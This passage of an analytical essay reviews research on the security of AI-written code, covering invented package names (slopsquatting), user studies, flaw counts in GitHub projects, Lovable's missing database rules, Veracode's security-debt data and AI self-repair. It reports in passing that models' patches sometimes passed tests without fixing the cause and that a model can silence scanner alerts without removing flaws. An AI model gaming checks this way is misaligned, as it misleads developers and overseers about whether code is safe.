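But feedback doesn't always lead to a proper fix. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex real vulnerabilities. In some runs, the models had a tool that checked each attempt. Few of the patches fully succeeded, and some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Repairing a difficult flaw in a large program is harder than writing a new function safely, so the success rate for new code may be higher. In both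 cases, though, a model may write code that only satisfies the tests.

The simplest way to help a model is to instruct it to write secure code. Veracode accepts that this might improve the scores but didn't test it. The benefit probably depends on the flaw. A reminder could easily lead a model to choose the safe database query, because that is always correct. It would help less with log injection if the code given to the model still didn't show where the logged text came from, unless the model cleaned all of the text. Trent recommends that companies require security instructions but doesn't measure how well they work.

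### Packages that don't exist

The invented package names in CSA's note can turn up in answers to ordinary questions. A developer might ask an assistant how to format delivery dates and get a recommendation for a package that nobody has published. Usually the installation just fails. But an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next person who follows the same advice will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

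The main evidence comes from a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write hundreds of thousands of code samples and checked whether the recommended packages existed. According to Trent's summary, about 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented, with more than 205,000 different names. The rate was about 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run, and 5.2% for commercial ones.

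The 19.7% figure mostly reflects open models. For the two rates to average 19.7%, only about 12% of the recommended packages can have come from commercial models. The 5.2% rate for commercial models would have been more useful to a company whose developers used a commercial assistant. The 19.7% is also a share of packages, not code samples, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the programs contained an invented package.

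These models, which include GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, are now old. They all date from June 2024 or earlier, since the researchers first released their paper that month. A current agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist sees the error and can choose another, which should make harmless mistakes less common. This doesn't protect against an attacker who has already registered the name, because the installation then succeeds.

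When the researchers repeated the same prompts, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker could therefore often find names to register just by asking a model many ordinary programming questions and noting which invented names kept returning. Most of the names weren't simple misspellings of real packages, so a filter that looks for near-matches would miss them.

### People with and without an assistant

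Studies with volunteers can provide the human comparison that Veracode's test lacks, by giving the same programming tasks to people with and without an AI assistant and comparing their code. CSA's note cites one such study, "Lost at C" by Sandoval and colleagues (2023), as evidence that people with an assistant write less secure code and are more confident in it.

"Lost at C" reports a study in which 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, a language in which small memory mistakes can create serious security holes. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The researchers called the effect small and concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risks.

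CSA's description fits a different study from the same year, "Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?" by Perry and colleagues at Stanford. They gave 47 people several security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and writing a database query. People with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. CSA most likely confused the two papers.

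The mistake turns a study that found little harm into evidence of harm. *Not All Agents Are Equal* describes the two studies' conclusions as partly conflicting, and an accurate summary would have mentioned both.

Both results could be right. Students writing C without help make many memory mistakes, so an assistant has to be quite bad to do worse. With encryption, an assistant can suggest an outdated method that runs perfectly, and a user who knows little about encryption has no reason to question it. The effect of an assistant may therefore depend on whether its user would notice a bad suggestion.

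Both studies were small, and both used versions of Codex, an OpenAI programming model from before ChatGPT. The volunteers mostly wrote short programs and could read every line the assistant suggested. Someone who asks an agent for a complete ordering system in 2026 has a far better model but reads much less of the code. These experiments can't show which of those changes matters more.

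## Studies of AI-written code in real projects

Researchers who study real projects first have to identify which code came from an AI tool. Some search for comments in which a programmer credits the tool. Others look for the signatures that certain tools leave in commits, or use a statistical detector that estimates from the code's style whether AI wrote it. Each method finds different code by different people, which affects the results at least as much as the choice of scanner.

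### Code that programmers credit to ChatGPT

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, relied on programmers' own statements to identify AI-written code. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot", which gave 82,413 results. They removed duplicates and documentation, and kept only the 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They then removed 586 files in which the phrase wasn't in a comment, which left 7,117. Well over 90% credited ChatGPT.

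They then ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, which raised at least one alert matching a CWE flaw type in 861 files (12.1%). The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and lower for TypeScript. The alerts range from SQL injection to failing to release a file or connection after use, so 12% is not the share of files that an attacker could exploit. They did not compare these files with human-written ones.

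Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written. If a programmer credited ChatGPT with one function and wrote the next five by hand, they would attribute any flaw in those five to ChatGPT. This probably happened quite often, because the median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, longer than many functions. The search could also pick up a comment like "use ChatGPT to summarise the review", which describes what a program does rather than who wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe checked a sample of results by hand but gave no error rate.

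Few professionals credit an AI assistant in a comment. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their sample leans towards students, less experienced developers and projects with strict documentation habits. Beginners would raise the flaw rate and careful documenters would lower it, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

They also compare tools by lines of code per flaw, where a higher number is better. These figures don't match the researchers' totals.

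| Lines per flaw | ChatGPT, as published | Copilot, as published | ChatGPT, from totals | Copilot, from totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 399 | 1,739 | 229 | 163 |
| JavaScript | 932 | 393 | 271 | 320 |
| TypeScript | 444 | 905 | 2,158 | 776 |

Copilot's Python files had 38,697 lines and 238 flaws, or one flaw every 163 lines. Schreiber and Tippe's figure of 1,739 lines per flaw would require about 414,000 lines. They may have averaged the ratios of individual files, but dividing total lines by total flaws reverses their ranking of the two tools in all three languages. Their advice to prefer Copilot for Python and TypeScript, and ChatGPT for JavaScript, therefore has little support.

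### Commits with a tool's signature

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signatures of AI tools, as Georgia Tech did for its count of CVEs. Because Liu and colleagues started from commits, and not from known vulnerabilities as Georgia Tech did, they could also count commits in which they found no problems.

Researchers collected 302,579 commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin from 6,299 public projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked). They scanned the affected files before and after each commit. They counted an issue only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed, so that older mistakes weren't attributed to the AI tool.

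| Kind of issue | Issues | Commits with at least one | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 5,142 | 1.7% |
| Any | 484,366 | 27,677 | 9.1% |

A code smell is something that makes code harder to maintain, such as a variable that nothing uses. Code smells make up most of the 9.1%, and only 1.7% of commits raised a security alert.

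Some of the security alerts flagged code that attackers couldn't yet exploit. In a project called hysteria2, Copilot wrote code that ran a fixed command through the operating system's shell. An attacker could exploit this if someone later added a visitor's text to the command. Other alerts were more serious. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote code that inserted a table name supplied by the user into a database command, the same mistake the furniture company made. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks.

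Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand and found that 86% were real. Security alerts make up less than 5% of all issues, so a random sample of that size would contain about five of them. The check therefore provides very little evidence about how accurate the security alerts are.

Like Georgia Tech's count, the sample leaves out unsigned AI-written code, including nearly all of Copilot's suggestions. The 100-star minimum favours established projects, whose maintainers probably review code more carefully than most.

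#### How long the issues last

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones should be left. It looks as if most issues disappear within weeks and the rest stay for a long time.

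The true survival rate is probably higher than 22.7%. The published error rates imply that, in a sample checked by hand, the software marked 54 issues as gone when 9 of them were still there. It marked another 45 as surviving, and 6 of those had gone. If the same error rates apply to all the issues, the survival rate is:

22.7% × 39/45 + 77.3% × 9/54 = 33%

This is a rough correction from a small sample. It also covers mostly code smells, which few people hurry to fix.

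AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. People who add features to a growing program may well do the same. Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones because a commit without a signature may still contain AI-written code. They mention earlier research in which code smells also lingered in human-written projects.

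### Audits of whole applications

A vibe-coded application may have flaws that don't show up in any single file or commit. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) therefore examined complete applications. They looked for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds a web application from a description. They included an application only if its first commit was AI-signed and at least 90% of its commits and lines had AI signatures.

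Deng and colleagues found 9,041 such applications on GitHub. The median one had 100 files and 8,254 lines of code, with about eight days between its first and last commits. Of the web applications, 984 were live online, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 possible flaws. An AI agent then tried to confirm each one, partly with harmless requests to the live site, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed all of these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. These two checks eliminated almost half of the possible flaws, which is a good reason to be wary of studies that count unchecked alerts.

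Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw. The average was about six per application, and the researchers rated two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. The most common kind, present in 64% of applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they don't have permission for. Failures to check identity were also common. The login code in one application had no password check, only a comment to add one later, so anyone who entered a registered email address was logged in as that user.

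More than half of the flaws violated a requirement that the user probably never mentioned, such as that the server must check permissions. In laboratory tests, models also tend to leave out protections that nobody requests.

Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications. Alongside their own results they print figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common web flaws, in which only 3.74% of applications have broken access control. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures, which would make vibe-coded applications look 17 times worse, because they come from very different methods. A fair test would have the same auditors examine 200 small web applications that people had built in a hurry without AI, many of which might also have flaws.

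The 90% rule leaves out projects in which a programmer rewrote much of the AI's code, so the result applies to people who let the AI do nearly everything. It shouldn't be extended to professionals who use an assistant and read its output.

#### Running the same tasks again

Deng and colleagues also tested how easily AI agents reintroduce the flaws. They chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent running on GPT-5.6-Terra to build the same feature. They repeated the test with different instructions and models, three times each.

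| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent with added security guidance | 11.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |

Adding a few words about production to the request cut the rate at which the flaw returned by more than half. Asking the agent to check its own work hardly helped, and a detailed technical request made the flaw more common, apparently because the agent followed the details literally and used less of its own judgment. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent mentioned the risk and wrote the unsafe code anyway.

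The researchers looked only for the original flaw in each case. A run without it could still contain a new one, so the 11% is not the chance of getting an insecure application.

### One missing rule in Lovable's applications

CVE-2025-48757 is an access flaw that can appear in many applications built with Lovable. Suppose the furniture company asks Lovable for a page where customers can look up their orders. Lovable builds the page and can store the orders in Supabase, a hosted database service.

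On a traditional website, the company's server sits between the visitor's browser and the database and decides what each visitor may see. With Supabase, the browser can query the database through an API that Supabase generates from the tables. The browser connects with an anonymous token in the page's code. Anyone can copy this token, which is fine as long as the database has its own protection.

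The protection is called row-level security. It consists of rules in the database about which rows each visitor can read or change. For the orders table, the rule could be:

`customer_id = auth.uid()`

The rule requires the customer number on an order to match the account of the person requesting it, so customers can see only their own orders. Without this rule, a stranger can copy the token from the page, request the whole orders table and receive every customer's name and address.

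The page looks the same in both cases because it only requests the logged-in customer's orders. The person who asked for the page can test it for an hour and notice nothing wrong. A scanner that reads the page's code may also miss the mistake, which is a missing rule in the database.

According to Deng and colleagues, the CVE record describes insufficient rules of this kind in the databases behind Lovable's sites, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Attackers could read users' data without logging in. The CVE covers a mistake that many applications can have, each with its own database. Somebody has to correct the rules in each database, whereas one new version could fix a flaw in a shared package. Lovable can help write the rules, as Escape's *Methodology* points out, but its users still need to check the result, and many chose Lovable because they can't program.

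In January 2026, intruders got into the social network Moltbook's Supabase database, which had no row-level security, within three days of the site's launch. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the breach exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

### Scanning applications from outside

In October 2025, the security company Escape published the results of a search for such flaws in live applications. Escape says it covered more than 5,600 applications, though second-hand accounts sometimes say about 1,400. Over 4,000 of the applications came from Lovable, many from its public directory of launched projects.

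Escape's software read what each site sends to a browser, without access to the full source code that Deng and colleagues had read. It collected any keys and API addresses it found and requested data without logging in, avoiding anything that could damage a site. Escape reports over 2,000 vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

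Escape counted an exposed key as critical if it gave elevated privileges. Its main example is Supabase's "service role" key, which bypasses the row-level rules and should never leave the server. The anonymous token is different because every visitor is supposed to receive it.

Escape's title calls all 2,000 vulnerabilities "high-impact". OffSeq's *How we found +2k vulns, 400+ secrets and 175 PII instances*, an automated summary of Escape's announcement, describes them as medium severity, with 98 highly critical. Even if those 98 were all in different applications, they would affect fewer than 2% of the applications scanned. The true share could be much higher, since a cautious scan from outside misses many vulnerabilities. Escape found roughly one vulnerability for every three applications, while Deng and colleagues found six per application.

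*I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities*, by Andrei, reports that 65% of 100 GitHub projects had security issues and 58% had a critical one. People sometimes attribute these figures to Escape's scan, apparently by mistake. Andrei counted missing protection against cross-site request forgery as critical. In that attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The danger depends on how the site handles logins, so a missing defence isn't always critical. Andrei's figures also conflict, because 70% of the applications supposedly lacked this protection but only 65% had any security issue.

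The share of flawed applications depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) includes many low-severity and informational alerts. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports a search by the security firm Red Access for a specific kind of harm.

| Study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic Security | Any alert | 98% of applications |
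| Deng and colleagues | A flaw confirmed as exploitable | 91% of applications |
| Symbiotic Security | A critical alert | 16% of applications |
| Red Access | Exposed sensitive corporate data | 1.3% of 380,000 public assets |

The first and third rows describe the same 1,072 applications. Symbiotic Security put the 98% in its title.

### Why 12% of files and 91% of applications can both be right

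An application counts as flawed if there is a flaw anywhere in it. If each file has a 12% chance of containing one, and the files are independent of each other, the chance that an application with *n* files has at least one flaw is:

1 − 0.88ⁿ

| Files in the application | Chance of at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 100 | Almost 100% |

The median application in the collection by Deng and colleagues had 100 files. At that size, a flaw in 2.4% of files would make 91% of applications vulnerable. Similarly, if 1.7% of commits introduce a security issue, about 91% of projects with 140 commits will have had at least one.

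Flaws tend to cluster, because a developer or agent that forgets one permission check often forgets others. If the 1,186 flaws had been spread randomly across the 200 applications, probably no more than one or two applications would have been free of flaws, but 18 had none.

The studies also defined flaws differently, so converting one rate into another gives only a rough comparison. Schreiber and Tippe found 4,241 flaws in about 1.24 million lines, or 3.4 per 1,000 lines, even though 88% of the files were clean. That is about eight times the rate Deng and colleagues found, 0.41 per 1,000 lines, in a study where 91% of applications were vulnerable. The most likely reason is that Schreiber and Tippe counted scanner alerts without checking whether anyone could exploit them, while Deng and colleagues excluded everything they couldn't confirm.

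### Guessing authorship from style

None of these studies can show whether people would have done better. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does compare AI-written code with human-written code. It separates the two with a detector that combines five existing tools for recognising AI-written text. In principle, a detector can also find AI-written code that has no comment or signature, including Copilot's suggestions.

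The detector isn't very accurate. Wang and colleagues tested it on about 40,000 files that people wrote between 2008 and 2010 and the same number generated by 11 AI models, and it classified 72% of them correctly. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written, so a project that had never used AI would appear to be about 29% AI-written.

The detector may do even worse on newer code, since programming habits have changed a lot since 2010. TypeScript didn't exist until 2012, so the test can't have included human-written TypeScript. When Wang and colleagues ran the detector on the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, it labeled 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, the highest share of any language. Java had the lowest share, at 25%, which is less than the detector would be expected to flag if none of the code were AI-written.

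Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, even though ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November. False positives are a much better explanation for this than the one they give, which is the rapid adoption of Copilot.

They also applied the detector to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It attributed over 75% of the vulnerabilities to people and the rest to AI. Because it mislabels about 29% of human-written code as AI-written, it could have produced this result even if people had introduced all of the vulnerabilities.

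The flaws labelled as AI-written had a median severity of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the human ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human flaws. This may only mean that the detector labelled more web code as AI-written. The detector's mistakes also mix the two groups, which could easily hide a real difference in severity.

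### Where "2.74 times" comes from

The "2.74 times" figure that *Beyond Pass@k* wrongly credited to Veracode comes from CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, announced the report in December 2025. It used automated tools to review 470 open-source pull requests, labelling 320 as AI-co-authored and 150 as human.

The 2.74 ratio applies only to cross-site scripting, one of the four flaws in Veracode's test. Pixee's *AI Code Ships With 2.74× More Security Flaws* defines the ratio correctly in its text, but its headline applies it to all security flaws. The ratio for issues of every kind, including readability and logic, was about 1.7. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports averages of 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one.

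CodeRabbit seems to overstate the severity of the issues it finds. According to Pixee, it found 341 critical issues per 100 AI pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. Open-source software would hardly work if the average human pull request had more than two critical problems.

The human group is also small. If it had five cases of cross-site scripting, a ratio of 2.74 would mean about 29 cases in the AI group, and two more human cases would bring the ratio below 2. Some of the code in the human group may have been written with AI. CodeRabbit's David Loker admitted that authorship was hard to check, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*.

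The bigger problem is that CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, whatever its length. Pull requests have grown quickly with the use of AI. IBM cites figures from Cursor in which the average number of lines per pull request rose by roughly 250% in a year. CodeRabbit's sample is older and may look quite different, but the effect of length is easy to work out:

| Length of AI pull requests compared with human ones | All issues per line | Cross-site scripting per line |
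|---|---|---|
| Same length | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.7 times as long | Equal | 1.6 times |
| 2.7 times as long | 0.6 times | Equal |

Neither CodeRabbit's ratios nor the comparison by Wang and colleagues shows that AI writes more flaws per line than people do. CodeRabbit could get much closer to an answer by dividing its counts by the number of lines each group changed.

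## Whether review and repair keep up

CSA also claims, in the second half of its headline, that security debt grows faster than organisations can fix it. A rise in new flaws isn't enough to prove this, because a company's backlog also depends on its repairs:

open flaws next month = open flaws now + new flaws − fixed flaws

Suppose the furniture company finds 100 new flaws a month and its developers fix 10% of all open flaws each month. The backlog levels off at 1,000, because the developers are then fixing 100 flaws a month, as many as arrive. If AI doubles the new flaws to 200 a month and the developers still fix 10%, the backlog levels off at 2,000. But if they can never fix more than 100 a month, the backlog grows by 100 every month indefinitely. To test CSA's claim, researchers would need monthly counts of new and fixed flaws in the same organisations, from before they adopted AI until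 well afterwards.

Apiiro published a figure for its customer's new findings but none for fixes. Liu and colleagues counted both new security issues and fixes in signed AI commits to public projects, and found that these commits introduced about 1.5 times as many issues as they fixed. That ratio doesn't cover whole projects, because people may have fixed other issues in commits without a signature. The nearest evidence for companies comes from Veracode, which measures how fast its customers fix flaws but doesn't publish how many new flaws they have each month.

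### Security debt among Veracode's customers

Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) is based on scans of 1.6 million applications. It counts a flaw as debt once it has been open for more than a year, and as critical debt if it is also severe and easy to exploit.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical debt | 50% | 60% |
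| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Applications with a high-severity flaw | 56% | 51% |
| Time to fix half of all flaws | 252 days | 243 days |

Debt became more common even though flaws became slightly rarer and repairs slightly faster. These percentages don't establish Veracode's conclusion that flaws are arriving faster than its customers can fix them, though it may be true. The 82% is the share of organisations with at least one old flaw, so it doesn't measure the size of anyone's backlog. An organisation that starts scanning more of its applications is also more likely to have an old flaw in at least one, and Veracode lists wider testing among the causes of the rise.

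Veracode puts the median organisation's fix capacity at around 10% of its flaws a month. Its chart for individual applications seems to show a median of 4.4%, with the top tenth at 16.2% or more. Cyentia, the research firm that analysed the data, writes in its summary, *2026 State of Software Security*, that fix capacity "hasn't moved much". If capacity is a percentage, the backlog doesn't have to keep growing, although Veracode argues that it must. The furniture company also fixes a constant 10%, and its backlog levels off.

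Some of Veracode's customers scanned the wrong files by mistake, and when they scanned the right ones, the software marked thousands of findings as fixed. The largest 0.01% of these events made up more than a tenth of all closed findings, so Veracode left such mass closures out of its count of repairs.

Veracode didn't measure how much of the rise in debt came from AI, because AI-written code usually has no label. The timing suggests that coding agents contributed very little. Veracode's notes on method mention a change from November 2025, so its data probably end around then. A flaw that counted as debt by that date must have been known by late 2024, months before the first Claude Code commits. Copilot's suggestions are older and could have added some of the flaws, but Veracode says debt has been rising year after year.

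AI could also have increased the debt indirectly, if developers were so busy with new AI-written code in 2025 that they left old flaws unfixed. Repairs got slightly faster, which is mild evidence against this. Coding agents can't have much direct effect on these figures until the 2027 edition.

Veracode reports that high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that are both severe and likely to be exploited, rose from 8.3% to 11.3% of all flaws, which it calls a 36% surge. That share would also rise if developers fixed many harmless flaws and left the dangerous ones. Veracode suggests AI-written code as a possible cause in one chapter and calls the rise "likely supply chain related" in another.

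### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

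The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. By this method, AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it may or may not have come from AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Apiiro's customer also had larger pull requests, but fewer of them.

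The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
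| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

Despite this, He and colleagues found that reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests across the company. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. This is decent evidence that the company's software didn't suddenly start breaking.

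It is much weaker evidence about security. Developers usually revert a change when something visibly stops working, and the furniture company's search page worked for every employee who typed in a name. When somebody finds a security flaw, they normally fix it with a new change, like the one that separated the command from the customer's name, and that would count as a bug fix. Security flaws also take a long time to surface, and much of the company's AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

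Pull requests for bug fixes rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old code or new. They found that developers who merged an AI-written change were not unusually likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks. But two weeks is too short to catch most security fixes, and someone else may make them.

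This company is well placed to test CSA's claim. It has the full history of its code, a label on AI-written pull requests and records of who used which tool. If it ran one scanner with the same settings over each month's version of the code, it could count the flaws introduced and repaired each month.

Most other evidence on security review is self-reported. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, in which 58% said they ship code faster than security review can keep up with. The article is by the chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. The figures from He and colleagues make the answers believable, but the answers don't show how many flaws got through.

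### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed. With all generations of tools combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

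The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work unattended, because those agents can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, the formula is:

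output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by only 21%. A tenfold increase raises output by 26%, and adding even more code barely raises it further. Even with unlimited code, output doubles only if human effort rises by about 59%.

The model explains the pattern well, but few releases doesn't mean that reviewers are stopping bad code. Many teams publish on a schedule, so they may release once a month however much code they write. If the extra commits went into released software, each release would contain nearly twice as many commits as before (2.4 ÷ 1.3), along with any flaws in them. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from measures such as ratings and downloads, and did not measure security.

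### What CSA recommends

CSA advises companies to scan every commit, block exposed secrets, require human review of authentication and cryptography, and record which code AI wrote. All four measures are sensible, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

Scanning every commit probably wouldn't interrupt developers often, because only 1.7% of AI-signed commits in the public projects that Liu and colleagues studied introduced a security alert. Developers would also learn about a flaw while they still remember the code. But a scanner that reads code can fail to notice that a database rule is missing, as one was in some of Lovable's applications. Scanning also doesn't help a company that already knows about its flaws and hasn't fixed them.

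There is a particularly good reason to block commits that contain secrets. A committed password stays in the project's history even if the developer deletes it the next day, so the company has to replace it. Escape's search of live applications showed that the problem is real, but Escape didn't test whether blocking works. The tool would also have to let through keys that are meant to be public, such as Supabase's anonymous token, or developers would soon learn to ignore it.

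The case for human review is stronger for authentication than for cryptography. Broken access control was the most common flaw in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited, so a company should include permissions as well as logins in CSA's rule. In Veracode's laboratory test, models did well on cryptography and very badly on log injection, which the rule wouldn't cover. Perry's study found that people with an assistant wrote less secure encryption code, but they used a much older model.

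A rule for a few sensitive areas is more realistic than asking people to read everything. It could still achieve little if reviewers approve the code without comment, as they did for about half of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. A requirement to write down who should have access and how the code enforces this would be harder to satisfy with one click.

Recording which code AI wrote would help answer questions like the one about security debt, though it wouldn't make the code safer. Missing signatures are the main reason Georgia Tech's count of AI-linked CVEs is so uncertain. The company studied by He and colleagues labeled its AI-assisted pull requests, which shows that labeling is feasible. But by the end of the study, about 90% of its pull requests had the label, so it no longer helped reviewers decide where to look. The label also applied to a whole pull request,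 which may include lines that a person wrote.

### How well AI repairs its own code

If people can't review all the code, AI might be able to find and repair the flaws before anyone sees them. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this with four Claude models on 26 Python tasks covering nine types of flaw.

A model first wrote the program. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, checked it, and the same model reviewed it and made its own list of flaws. Surikov's software added examples of real vulnerabilities of the same type, information about how attackers use them and advice on avoiding them. The model then rewrote the program, and the scanners checked it again. In one version of the test, the model saw only the list from its review and the added information. In the other, it also saw the scanners' findings. Surikov ran each version ten times with each model.

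| Average findings per program | Before repair | Repair with reviewer's list | Repair with list and scanner findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| All four | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Findings fell by 42% when the model had the reviewer's list and by 57% when it also saw the scanner findings. The 57% probably overstates the improvement a little, because the same scanners produced the alerts and measured the result, and a model can sometimes silence an alert without removing the flaw. The 42% doesn't have this problem, since the model never saw the alerts.

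The repairs also introduced flaws. Depending on the model and version, 15% to 22% of the rewritten programs had at least one new kind of finding. In the version with scanner findings, Surikov counted 278 new findings across 1,040 rewritten programs. About 600 findings remained, or 0.58 per program. If the two counts use the same unit, the repair introduced nearly half of the remaining findings and removed about three-quarters of the original ones. Running the repair again might remove many of the new findings, but Surikov didn't test that.

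Surikov didn't check whether the repaired programs still worked, or how many of the scanners' alerts were false. A model could score well by deleting a useful but unsafe feature. The 26 short tasks are also very different from a company's whole codebase.

Prevention may work better than repair. Surikov cites a study by Kharma and colleagues in which detailed instructions about specific flaws cut vulnerabilities by 94.5% on the collection the 26 tasks came from. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models, languages and tests differed.

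Surikov cites SAST-Genius, which reportedly cut a scanner's false alarms by 91% by having a language model read the alerts and discard the ones it classified as wrong. The figure would be more informative alongside the number of real flaws that the model discarded by mistake. In their audits, Deng and colleagues rejected only 8% of the flaws that an AI agent had confirmed. Most of what Mythos reported in curl was wrong, perhaps because curl is an old and heavily tested program with fewer easy flaws left to find.

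### Can repair grow as fast as writing?

Some people expect human review to remain the bottleneck, and the studies by He and Demirer support this view. Others expect AI repair to grow along with AI writing, because a company that can pay for ten times as many coding agents can also pay for more agents to check and fix their work. Some evidence also supports this view. The company that He and colleagues studied extended automated review from about a fifth of its pull requests to more than four-fifths, far faster than it could have hired reviewers. Mozilla's work with Anthropic also led to a jump in security fixes for Firefox.

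But writing the fix often isn't what takes the time. According to Veracode, half of the flaws in third-party packages are still open after 358 days, compared with 243 days for all flaws. For many of these packages, a fix already exists and the company only has to install a newer version. In the Linux Foundation's survey, the most common reason for delaying fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%).

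An AI agent can also help with this by installing the new version, running the company's tests and repairing whatever breaks. The better the tests, the more the company can trust the result. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can clear bottlenecks as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, but Apiiro's example of the authorization header did depend on such knowledge.

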